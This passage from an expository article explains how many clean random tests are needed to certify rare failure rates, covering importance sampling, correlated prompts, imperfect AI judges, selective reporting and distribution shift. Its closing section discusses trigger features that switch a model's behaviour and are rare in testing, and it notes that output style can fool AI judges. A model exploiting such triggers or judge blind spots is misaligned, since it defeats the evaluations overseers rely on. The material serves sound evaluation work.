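| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
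| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |
| 1 in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million | about 6.9 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3.0 billion | about 4.6 billion | about 6.9 billion |

At a thousand tests a second, three billion tests would take about 35 days.

### Measuring a rate costs more than ruling it out

Near a failure rate of one half, the 1/t² in Hoeffding's formula is also unavoidable. If one routine fails 49% of the time and another 51%, they average 49 and 51 failures in 100 tests, but chance typically moves each count by about 5, so the results hardly distinguish them. In 10,000 tests they average 4,900 and 5,100 failures, and chance typically moves each count by about 50. The gap between the averages grows in proportion to n, while the scatter grows in proportion to √n. To make the gap four times the scatter, a tester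 needs n = 1/t² tests, where t is 0.01 here.

No other way of using the scores avoids this, because once the failures are counted, their order gives no further information about p. *The Price of List Replicability* (2026) states the general result that every algorithm that estimates the biases of d coins to within t needs a number of tosses at least proportional to d/t². When p is near one half, only the constant factor in Hoeffding's formula can be improved.

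A fixed margin is seldom useful for a rare failure. An estimate of 0.0001 with a margin of 0.01 tells a tester little, so the margin has to shrink along with the failure rate p. Estimating p to within a fraction ε of its true value takes a number of tests proportional to 1/(ε²p). *An unbiased estimate for the mean of a {0,1} random variable* (2013) proves a lower limit of this form. For a failure rate of 0.0001, an error of at most 10% and 95% confidence, the limit is more than 800,000 runs on average.

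The bell-curve approximation suggests that about 3.8 million tests would be enough to estimate the failure rate accurately. That is far more than the 29,956 failure-free tests that would rule out a rate of 0.0001. A tester who only has to show that a product meets its target should therefore not try to estimate the rate that accurately.

### The price of allowing one failure

The numbers in the table assume that every test passes. At 95% confidence, 299 tests certify a success rate of at least 99% only if none fails. Allowing for one failure raises the number of tests to 473, and allowing for two raises it to 628.

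The extra tests give a good product a better chance of passing. A product that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 26% chance of failing at least one of 299 tests. Its chance of failing two or more of 473 is about 8%.

*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) gives an example of this problem. Lee's system uses a small language model to read a long series of events, each of which rearranges five items, while a separate program tracks the arrangement. A test passes only if the model reads all 43,687 events correctly. The system first passed all 299 tests. On a fresh machine, it passed 298 of 299 new tests because the model misread one event out of about 13 million. This lowered the certified success rate to 98.4%, below the target of 99%.

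Lee then ran a separate sample of 473 tests, a size chosen to allow one failure. The system passed 472, which certifies a success rate of 99.001%. Trying new samples until one succeeds would weaken the guarantee, but Lee reported the results separately. Combined, the two later samples had two failures in 772 tests, which certifies a success rate of about 99.2%.

For any larger number of failures, the tester can use the exact binomial bound, which is the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is δ. Bernot and colleagues give a different rule, which is wrong because it uses the probability of exactly k failures. After 100 failures in 10,000 tests, that probability is below 5% at every failure rate, so their equation has no solution for δ = 5%. Their rule then returns the observed rate, 1%, as the upper bound, but the true rate would exceed a bound set this way about half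 the time. The exact binomial bound is about 1.18%.

### A million years of testing

Aircraft control systems have to meet much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a 10-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the average time to a failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. They calculate how long a tester would have to wait, on average, to see one failure:

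| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

These times are too short to certify the target with high confidence. A system that only just meets the target has a 37% chance of running for 1.14 million years without a failure, so a failure-free test of that length gives 63% confidence. For 95% confidence, the tester needs three times as long, or about 3.4 million years on one copy and 342 years on 10,000 copies.

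Testing faster than real time can help, because the number of inputs is what matters. A flight-control system processes ten or more inputs every second. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. They doubt that real-time systems could benefit much, because designers tend to use all the computing power available.

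That objection is weaker now if the tester can simulate the system. If each machine ran the simulation 1,000 times faster than real time, 100,000 machines would cover 10¹⁰ hours in 100 hours. The simulated inputs would then be the weak point, because an unrealistic simulation could easily miss a situation that causes one failure in a billion missions.

Butler and Finelli also examine two ways to avoid the testing. One is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In the data they use, successive repairs reduced one program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. Their target for a system with ten inputs a second is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would reach that target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

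The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But people make similar mistakes. When the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

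A tester could try to show that particular versions are independent, but this takes as long as testing the whole system. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Anyone who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate hundreds of times too low.

### A billion uses a day

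Even a low failure rate can produce many failures if enough people use the product. It takes a million clean tests to certify a rate of at most three failures in a million runs. If people use the product a billion times a day, that rate still allows about 3,000 failures a day.

Some AI products already operate on this scale. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Language models receive billions of queries a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026).

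If a product is used a billion times a day, the tester needs three billion clean tests, or three days' worth of use, to certify an average of at most one failure a day. For any product and period, certifying at most one expected failure takes three times as many clean tests as there will be uses. Users of a popular product will soon have run it far more often than the testers did, though mostly with no judge to record the failures.

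### Dividing the domain into parts

Testers often divide the domain into parts and test each one, but Hamlet and Taylor found that this gains little over drawing inputs at random.

In a simple model, the input domain is divided into k parts, and a random input is equally likely to fall in each. The tester either runs one random test in each part or draws k inputs from the whole domain. Dividing the domain helps most when all the failures are in one part. Even then, with 50 parts and a failure rate of one in 1,000, random testing is 98% as likely to find a failure as testing each part. If failures fill one part completely, one test per part is certain to find a failure, while random testing finds one about 63% of the time.

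Hamlet and Taylor also simulated parts of unequal size, most with low failure rates and a few with very high ones. Random testing was at least 80% as effective as dividing the domain in these trials. The figure was 77% in another trial, where they made random tests less likely to fall in the parts with high failure rates. They concluded that dividing the domain helps when the tester already knows where failures are likely, for example in code by the least experienced programmer on the project.

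Dividing the domain gives no such gain for a certificate. Suppose the tester runs one test in each of n equally likely parts whose failure rates average p. The chance that all n tests pass is the product of the parts' pass rates. For a given average, that product is largest when the rates are equal, so the chance is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. Dividing the domain this way therefore never makes the test weaker. But the chance is exactly (1 − p)ⁿ when every part has failure rate p, and a certificate must hold in that case too, so the number of tests needed stays the same.

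If the tester of the square-root routine cuts [0,1] into 10,000 equal stretches and draws one input from each, the chance of missing the hidden interval is at most 25%, compared with 37% for 10,000 ordinary draws. If the same failures were spread evenly over all the stretches, the chance of missing them would be 37% with either method.

Hamlet and Taylor warn that carefully dividing the input domain can create false confidence. One passing test in each of 100 parts supports only the claim that the program fails less than about once in 25 runs, however cleverly the tester chose the parts.

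### Importance sampling

A tester who suspects a particular region can test it more heavily and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. Let P be the distribution whose failure rate the tester wants to know and Q the distribution that supplies the tests. Each failure at an input x counts as P(x)/Q(x) failures instead of one:

p̂ = (1/n)(Z₁P(X₁)/Q(X₁) + … + ZₙP(Xₙ)/Q(Xₙ)).

If Q makes an input 50 times as likely as P does, a failure on that input counts one-fiftieth as much. The two effects cancel, so the estimate is right on average, provided that Q can produce every failing input that P can.

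Suppose the tester of the square-root routine suspects the stretch of width 0.01 around x = 0.25, and draws half of the inputs from that stretch and half from the whole of [0,1]. Inputs in the stretch are then 50.5 times as likely as under uniform sampling. If the hidden interval lies in that stretch, 10,000 tests produce about 50 failures instead of one, and the estimate of p is typically within about 14% of the truth. Uniform sampling would need about 505,000 tests to be as accurate.

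In principle, the number of tests can be cut to one. If Q produced only failing inputs, in the same proportions as P does, every test would return exactly p. But as *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out, constructing this Q requires knowing p, the number the tester is trying to find.

The estimate can be too low if the routine also fails in a region the tester didn't suspect. Suppose it has a second failure interval of width 0.0001 far from 0.25, so that p is 0.0002. Only half of the 10,000 tests can reach this interval, and there is a 61% chance that they all miss it. If they do, the tester sees about 50 failures near 0.25 and reports a rate of about 0.0001 with an apparent error of 14%. That is half the true rate, and the tester can't detect the mistake from the data.

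Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that this can happen in a much more extreme form. They consider a quantity that follows the standard bell curve and causes a failure if it is very high or very low, while the tester samples only around the high threshold. For example, suppose failures occur above 4 and below −3. The true failure rate is about 0.0014, nearly all of it from the low side. A tester who samples from a bell curve centred on 4 would need around a trillion inputs to expect even one below −3. The estimate settles at about 0.00003, which is more than 40 times too low but still passes the usual accuracy check.

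Algorithms that search for a good Q automatically can fail in the same way. Arief and colleagues avoid this by assuming that making a failing input more extreme in every coordinate never turns it into a passing one. They can then draw a boundary guaranteed to enclose all the failures and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. A follow-up, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), shows that some standard methods can still underestimate the rate without warning even when the assumption holds. Black-box tests also can't confirm this assumption about the failure set.

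A common precaution is to draw some of the tests from P, as the tester in the example did. This limits how much any single failure can count, but ruling out failures elsewhere doesn't take fewer tests. With half the tests drawn from P, ruling out an unsuspected failure region of probability p takes about 6/p tests, twice as many as sampling from P alone.

Experiments on language models show that far fewer tests can be enough when failures cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. An algorithm that learned to sample such values more often cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156, but by a factor of only one to five for many combinations of model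 and problem. It helped little when the errors were scattered.

The algorithm learns from failures, so it needs some to start. Kim and colleagues left out combinations with too few failures to measure the savings reliably. For those with no failures in a million runs, they reported the exact binomial bound, as a tester would without importance sampling.

Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a prompt can produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 runs. Angell and colleagues estimated such rates by altering a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweighting the results to correct for this. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

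Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, changed the model's weights instead and tested events as rare as one in a billion. In one family of events, those rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting training. The estimates are rough, however. With 128 samples each from a small model, 95% of repeated estimates were off by at most a factor that averaged about 16.

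These methods need access to the model's internals, so they are not black-box tests, and they produce estimates instead of certificates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that methods that search over inputs sometimes miss the event altogether and return an estimate of exactly zero. The paper recommends choosing a method according to which errors matter. When underestimates are worse than overestimates, as they usually are in safety work, a method that tends to overestimate can be the better choice.

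### Proving part of the domain correct

The most reliable way to cut the number of tests is to prove that most of the domain contains no failures. Suppose a proof covers everything except a region that has probability w under the use distribution. If the function fails on a fraction r of inputs drawn from that region, its overall failure rate is wr. To certify an overall rate of at most p, it is enough to show that r is at most p/w. At 95% confidence, this takes about 3w/p tests with no failures inside the region, instead of 3/p over the whole domain.

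If someone proves that the square-root routine is correct outside the stretch of width 0.01 around 0.25, a tester can certify a failure rate of one in 10,000 with 299 clean tests in that stretch, instead of 29,956 over the whole of [0,1].

Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, apply this calculation to a target of one failure in a billion runs:

| Share of use left unproved (w) | Clean tests needed |
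|---|---|
| Everything | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 in a billion or less | none |

The proof rules out most of the failure sets that could fool the tester, and the lower limit on testing still applies to the rest. But someone has to read the program, so the method can't be used on a true black box.

Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, divides the work automatically. It looks for regions where a logic solver can prove that every input gives the same verdict, and it samples from the rest. One of their examples is a safety monitor that receives mostly small whole numbers. The solver proves that every input below 50 is safe, and those inputs make up 99.4% of use. The code for larger inputs may be too hard for the solver, so DiSE tests there, and each test is about 175 times as informative as an ordinary draw.

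In experiments, DiSE needed about 520 runs to determine whether a program that classifies server loads met its reliability target. When the target was close to the true rate, plain sampling was still inconclusive after 200,000 runs. Sampling took less effort when failures were common, above about one run in 100, because DiSE's proofs took more effort than they saved. On 126 programs from a software-verification competition, DiSE gave the narrower interval on 64 and plain sampling on 62. DiSE also found the exact failure rate for 59 of the programs, which sampling never did.

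DiSE works on deterministic programs with finitely many possible inputs. The calculation behind the table also works on infinite domains, but it requires the exact use distribution, because w depends on it. Suppose a tester believes that one use in 1,000 falls in the unproved region and runs three million tests there without a failure. If the true share is one use in 100, the tests support an upper bound of only one failure in 100 million uses, which is ten times the target.

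## What must be true of the tests for the bound to hold?

A certificate depends on how the tester ran the tests as well as on how many passed. The calculations assume that the tests were independent, that the judge was right, and that the tester fixed the function and the stopping rule before starting. If one of these assumptions is false, a tester can report 95% confidence when the true figure is far lower. (The certificate also covers only the test distribution, so a different use distribution is a separate problem.)

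### Prompts that share a template

Suppose a tester writes 50 prompt templates and makes 20 variants of each by changing names and numbers. If a language model answers all 1,000 prompts acceptably, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 0.30% on the failure rate at 95% confidence. But variants of one template tend to pass or fail together, so the 1,000 results contain less information than 1,000 independent ones.

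The correlation ρ measures this tendency. It is 0 if the variants' results are unrelated and 1 if all the variants of a template always get the same result. With v variants per template, each score has v − 1 others that tend to move with it, which multiplies the variance of the observed failure rate by 1 + (v − 1)ρ. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing by it gives the effective sample size:

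n_eff = n/(1 + (v − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, and the 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 95 independent ones. Adding more variants of the same 50 templates would hardly help, because they are equivalent to at most 50/ρ, or 100, independent prompts. If templates have different numbers of variants, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using the average number as an approximation.

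Correlations can be large in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 responses to each prompt, and responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258. Its 2,400 responses therefore gave as much information as 407 independent ones.

Putting 95 into the zero-failure formula raises the bound from 0.30% to 3.1%. Kaur warns against this shortcut because the design effect describes variance, while the exact bound needs a whole number of independent tests. Kaur's alternative is a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. The model gives a bound of about 1.7% in this example.

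The beta-binomial bound is lower because it assumes a particular pattern of failures. With the same correlation, failures could be concentrated in a few templates that each fail on about half their variants, which would make them harder to find and raise the bound to 3.1%. The shortcut is therefore close to the worst case after a clean run, and is safer for a tester who doesn't know the pattern.

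Both methods need a value for ρ, which a run with no failures can't provide. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for tests with several questions about one passage or one question translated into many languages. These standard errors estimate the dependence from the data, but they also need some failures.

Without a value for ρ, the tester can count each template as a single test. Fifty templates with no failures give a bound of 5.8%, whatever the correlation. Writing 1,000 templates and using each once is better, if they are independent draws from the test distribution.

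### Runs that affect later runs

Running tests in sequence can also make them correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) explains that failures may cluster, among other reasons, because one failure corrupts the software's internal state and causes the next, or because the inputs drift into a region where the software fails and stay there for a while.

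Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two numbers: the failure rate p and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another. The tests are independent if λ equals p. The chance that all n tests pass is

(1 − p)(1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹.

Software that fails once in 1,000 runs on average passes 2,995 independent tests about 5% of the time. If λ, the correlation between successive results, is 0.9, it passes them 74% of the time. If λ is 1, every test repeats the first result, so the software passes any number of tests with probability 99.9%, and tests after the first add no evidence. Resetting the software between tests and drawing the inputs in random order can remove much of this dependence.

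A Bayesian assessor can include doubts about independence in the prior. Salako and Zhao consider assessors who want a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 and assign a 5% probability to positive correlation between test results. They calculate the lowest confidence in meeting that target that is consistent with the assessors' beliefs. As failure-free tests accumulate, this confidence first rises, then falls towards zero.

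This happens because a very long clean run is unlikely even for good software. Software that fails independently once in 20,000 runs has less than a 1% chance of passing 100,000 tests, whereas software that fails once in 1,000 runs but always repeats its first result has a 99.9% chance. The long run therefore favours the explanation that the tests are stuck on one result, perhaps because they are all easy or the judge can't detect the failures. In their later paper, Salako and Zhao find that a clean record can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with some failures.

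The result is pessimistic by design, since it places all of the assessor's doubt where it most weakens the conclusion. It also assumes the software can't be perfect. Preliminary results suggest that assuming independence does much less harm if the assessor assigns some probability to the software being perfect, because perfection would explain a run of any length without failures.

### A judge that misses failures

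Suppose the judge never rejects a correct output but misses a fraction m of failures at random. It then rejects outputs at a rate of (1 − m)p, and this is the rate that the tests bound. If u is the bound on rejections, then

p ≤ u/(1 − m).

After 2,995 clean tests, u is 0.001. If the judge misses a fifth of failures, the bound on p is 0.00125. To restore it to 0.001, the tester needs 3,744 clean tests in total.

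If the judge also rejects a fraction f of correct outputs, the rejection rate is q = f + (1 − m − f)p. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this relation to convert a limit on the failure rate into a limit on the rejection rate. Solving it for p gives

p = (q − f)/(1 − m − f).

*ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents stay within the boundaries of a task, uses the same correction because its AI judge flags too many violations. It reports the corrected figures only as a check on its main results.

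Subtracting an estimated false-alarm rate is risky when failures are rare. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs and the tester estimates that rate from 1,000 correct outputs, the estimate is typically off by about 0.3 percentage points. That error is three times the failure rate of one in 1,000 that the tester wants to certify. Having a person recheck every rejected output is safer, because the tester then has to correct only for missed failures.

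The tester also has to measure m. If the judge catches 80 of 100 known failures, the tester can split the 5% chance of error equally between the bound on m and the bound on the rejection rate. At 97.5% confidence each, m is at most 29% and the rejection rate after 2,995 clean tests is at most 0.00123. Together, these limit p to about 0.0017, compared with 0.00125 when m is known to be 20%. Feng and colleagues find a similar loss in their experiments, where every practical method had less power than a test that used the judge's true error rates.

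The method estimates these rates from a small set of human-labelled outputs. If the function fails once in 1,000 runs, a random set of 100 outputs has a 90% chance of containing no failures, so the tester probably can't use it to measure m. The tester has to collect failures from elsewhere, and the judge may miss these failures more or less often than the failures that matter.

No correction is possible if the judge always misses one kind of failure and the tester doesn't know how common that failure is. For example, if the judge checks square roots only by squaring the output, a routine that always returns the negative root gets the same scores as a perfect one, so no formula applied to the scores can distinguish them.

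AI judges have such blind spots, though usually partial ones. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with violent content. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of a model's output could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. If the miss rate m rose from 10% to 34%, the correct bound after 2,995 clean tests would rise from 0.0011 to 0.0015.

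A judge's error rates can also change when it is moved from one model to another, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges against 6,442 human-checked labels. One answer is to estimate the rates separately for different kinds of output, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does. But this requires labelled examples of each kind, and people don't collect examples of failures they haven't anticipated.

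A judge can agree with people on almost every output and still miss every failure. If one output in 1,000 is a failure, a judge that accepts everything agrees with a perfect human judge 99.9% of the time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) finds that judges with high agreement scores can still produce many false findings, and concludes that nobody should rely on uncorrected judge scores alone.

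### Choosing the best of twenty versions

Suppose a company has 20 versions of a function, each with a failure rate of one in 1,000, and gives each version 2,995 independent tests. Each has about a 5% chance of passing them all. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The same is nearly true if the versions fail slightly more often than one time in 1,000, which makes a certificate of "at most 0.001" false. A company that publishes only the certificate of a version that passed therefore has a chance of error far above 5%.

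The simplest correction for k versions is to allow each a δ/k chance of a false certificate, so that the chances add up to at most δ. For a limit of p, this takes about ln(k/δ)/p clean tests per version, or 5,989 for the 20 versions. A million versions would need only about 16,800 tests each. The versions can share one test set, because adding the chances doesn't require independence between versions. But the company must fix all the versions before drawing the tests. Alternatively, it can pick one version by any method and then run 2,995 new tests on it.

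*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same correction to certify many groups of cases at once. It considers a system that must be wrong at most 10% of the time in each group and is wrong 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of certification, a single group needs 179 examples, while fifty groups need 450 each. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the limit, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407 examples.

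Public rankings of AI models have had this selection problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues used simulations and real submissions to show that choosing the best-scoring version inflates its rating.

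### Reusing the tests after a change

Suppose the square-root routine fails one test in 10,000. The programmer adds a line that returns the right answer for that exact input, and the tester runs the same 10,000 tests again. They all pass, but the hidden interval is as wide as before and the failure rate is still one in 10,000.

The bound assumes that the tester draws the inputs independently of the function. That was true for the original routine, but the programmer used the tests to write the new one, so those tests are no longer a random sample of the new routine's behavior.

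This can happen without any intent to cheat. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so every classifier's true accuracy was 50%. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the strongest 500. The resulting classifier was right on more than 63% of the test examples. For a classifier fixed in advance, the chance of such a result is below 1 in 10¹⁴⁶ by Hoeffding's inequality.

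Drawing new tests after every change restores the guarantee. If new tests are hard to get, the tester can instead limit what the programmer learns by reporting only "pass" or "fail" and stopping at the first pass. Then, when writing the third version, the programmer knows only that the first two failed the tests. The programmer could have written the whole sequence of versions in advance, so the correction for k candidates applies, where k is the maximum number of rounds.

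Dwork and colleagues extend this idea to other kinds of feedback. If the programmer receives b yes-or-no answers, they can lead to at most 2ᵇ different versions. For a limit of one in 1,000, each answer requires about 693 extra tests. They also built an algorithm that compares an analyst's training results with the test set. If the two are close, the algorithm confirms it. Otherwise, it returns a value with random noise added. In the coin-toss experiment, this prevented the false 63%.

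### When the tester may stop

The exact binomial bound and Hoeffding's bound both assume that the tester chose n in advance. Checking the results early doesn't invalidate the zero-failure bound if any failure ends the attempt. That bound is false only if every test passes until it drops below p, and the chance of this is less than δ however often the tester checks.

Extending a test because of a failure weakens the guarantee. The reactor test required 4,603 demands without a failure for 99% confidence, or 6,636 if the tester had planned to allow one failure. If the tester plans for 4,603 and extends the test to 6,636 only when one demand fails, a system that just misses the target has about a 1.6% chance of passing instead of 1%. A tester who recalculates a 99% bound after every test and never stops is certain to get a false bound eventually, unless the true failure rate is zero.

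Littlewood and Wright avoid this problem with Bayesian rules. A Bayesian conclusion depends only on the prior and the numbers of passes and failures, so the reason for stopping doesn't matter. They compare two targets for the reactor, a 99% probability that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 and about a 99% probability that the next 46 demands all succeed. With a uniform prior, both targets require 4,602 demands if none fails, but the numbers required after a failure differ.

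| Failures so far | Total demands, target for the failure rate | Total demands, target for the next 46 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

If the first failure comes on the 4,602nd demand, the target for the failure rate requires 2,033 more clean demands, while the target for the next 46 demands requires 4,627. Littlewood and Wright prefer the stricter rule because it always requires a longer clean run after a failure and because it concerns what the operator wants to know. Both rules depend on the prior.

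The order of the tests matters too. For the reactor, the testers generated demands at random but, for convenience, ran them in batches by type of accident. Littlewood and Wright point out that such a test can't end at the first failure, because a different failure might have come first in the random order. The tester has to run all the planned demands and then count the failures.

A tester who wants to avoid a prior can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds, one for each n, that are all true at once with probability at least 1 − δ. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to the bound being valid no matter when the tester stops. If the chance that any of the bounds is false were more than δ, a tester who stopped at the first false one would be wrong with probability more than δ.

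One way to construct a confidence sequence is to divide δ among the possible stopping points, as *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) does with Hoeffding's inequality. For example, the nth bound can use δ/(n(n + 1)), because these amounts add up to δ. After 10,000 tests at 95% confidence, the margin is then 3.3% instead of 1.22%. A tester who plans to check the results only five times can use δ/5 each time, which gives a margin of 1.5%.

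A better method uses Ville's inequality, which *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) describes as a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times. It implies that a gambler who starts with $1 and plays fair or unfavourable games without borrowing has at most a 5% chance of ever holding $20.

In the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, S is the sum of the differences between p and the scores. For any fixed s above zero, let

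W = exp(sS − ns²/8).

W starts at 1. By Hoeffding's lemma, each test multiplies it by a factor whose expected value is at most 1, so W behaves like the gambler's money. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that W ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. Since S = n(p − p̂), it follows that with probability at least 1 − δ,

p < p̂ + ln(1/δ)/(sn) + s/8 for every n.

The tester has to choose s before testing, and can choose it to give the smallest margin at a planned number of tests. With s = 0.049, the margin at 10,000 tests is 1.22%, the same as in Hoeffding's original formula, so the option to stop early or late does not widen the margin there. The margin is slightly wider than Hoeffding's at other numbers of tests, such as 3.06% instead of 2.45% at 2,500 and 0.76% instead of 0.61% at 40,000.

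### One trained model or the method that trained it

A certificate for a trained model covers only that model. Fine-tuning the model, or retraining it with new data or even a different random seed, produces a new function with its own p. The old certificate doesn't cover the new function without a proof that the change didn't affect the failures.

A developer may want to certify the training method instead. Luo and Barber (2024) show in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* that this is much harder. To evaluate one trained model, a tester needs only enough examples that played no part in its training. But a training method's failure rate is an average over all the training sets it might receive, and each trained model reflects only one of those sets.

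A simple test of the method splits the data into separate batches. The tester trains a model on all but one example in each batch and tests it on the remaining one, so each batch gives one score, independent of the others. Luo and Barber prove that when the space of possible examples is infinite, no black-box test can do much better without further assumptions, even if the tester retrains on the same data any number of times.

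In their example, a label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the tester wants to show that a method does better than guessing. If the permitted chance of error is 5% and the tester has only one more example than the training set needs, even a method that always produces perfect models passes at most about 10% of the time. The same limit applies to any random test, but here each query is a whole training run. Certifying that a method's average failure rate is at most one in 1,000 takes about 2,995 clean batches, or about three billion examples if each model trains on a million.

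Luo and Barber also consider stable methods, meaning that losing one training example barely changes the models' errors on average. Assuming stability helps only if the method is so stable that different training sets produce models with nearly the same failure rate. Testing one model is then almost the same as testing the method.

### Functions with random outputs

Many language models give different responses to the same prompt. For these models, p is the probability of a failure over both the choice of prompt and the randomness in the response. The bounds still hold if each test draws a new prompt and a new response, because the scores are independent and each has expected value p. The settings that control the randomness are part of the function, so changing them can change p.

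The certificate then limits the average failure rate over prompts, though an individual prompt may fail much more often. A prompt that fails 1% of the time will probably pass a single test, but if 100 people send it once each, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets a bad answer.

Drawing several responses to each prompt correlates the results, just as using several variants of a template does. The failure rate could then count either prompts or responses, so a report has to specify which. In Kaur's example, from the model card for Anthropic's language model Claude 2, testers drew five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful results for four prompts. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce harmful results. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the share of responses that are harmful because the card doesn't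 give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

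## How can a learned model pass a random test and still fail in use?

The certificate covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs, even if the tester draws those inputs independently, judges every output correctly and leaves the model unchanged. If users' inputs follow a different distribution, the failure rate in use may be higher or lower, and the test results alone do not bound it.

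### When use differs from testing

Suppose no set of inputs is more than r times as likely in use as in testing. That goes for the failure set F too, so

p_use = Pr_use(X ∈ F) ≤ r × Pr_test(X ∈ F) = r × p_test.

After 10,000 uniform random tests with no failures, a tester can certify with 95% confidence that the square-root routine fails on at most 0.03% of uniformly drawn inputs. If a program draws its inputs evenly from an interval of width 0.01, those inputs are 100 times as likely as they were in the tests (r = 100), so the limit rises to 3%. For an interval of width 0.0001, r is 10,000 and the formula gives 300%, which is useless because a failure rate can't exceed 100%. If the program often sends the single number 0.1, no finite r exists, because that number has probability zero under the uniform distribution.

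Small differences between testing and use compound in long inputs. If each word of a 1,000-word prompt can be up to 1% more likely in use than in testing, given the words before it, the whole prompt can be up to 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as likely.

A few unusual inputs need not ruin the bound. Suppose the inputs that are more than r times as likely make up a share s of use. Counting all of them as failures gives

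p_use ≤ r × p_test + s.

With r = 2 and s = 0.1%, the certificate of 0.03% becomes a limit of 0.16%. A tester who has records of actual use, and can recognise the unusual inputs, can bound s by sampling. If 2,995 randomly chosen uses include none of them, s is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. (The two certificates are then both true with at least 90% confidence.)

Srivastava uses a cruder measure, the total variation distance τ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set. The failure rate in use can exceed the rate under the test distribution by at most τ. But a distance of only 0.01 raises a limit of 0.03% to 1.03%, so this measure helps little with rare failures unless the distributions in testing and use are nearly identical.

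### A trigger that is rare in testing

A trigger is a feature of the input that switches a model to different behaviour, and it can arise without anyone planting it. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. But a driver in a snowy region may meet snow on nearly every trip.

Srivastava compares a safe model with one that behaves differently only on triggers. Triggers make up a share ε of test inputs and a share δ′ of inputs in use. Every output has a loss from 0 to 1, and L is the gap between the average loss on triggers and on other inputs. The tester runs m independent tests and estimates the average loss in use. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

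(δ′L/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

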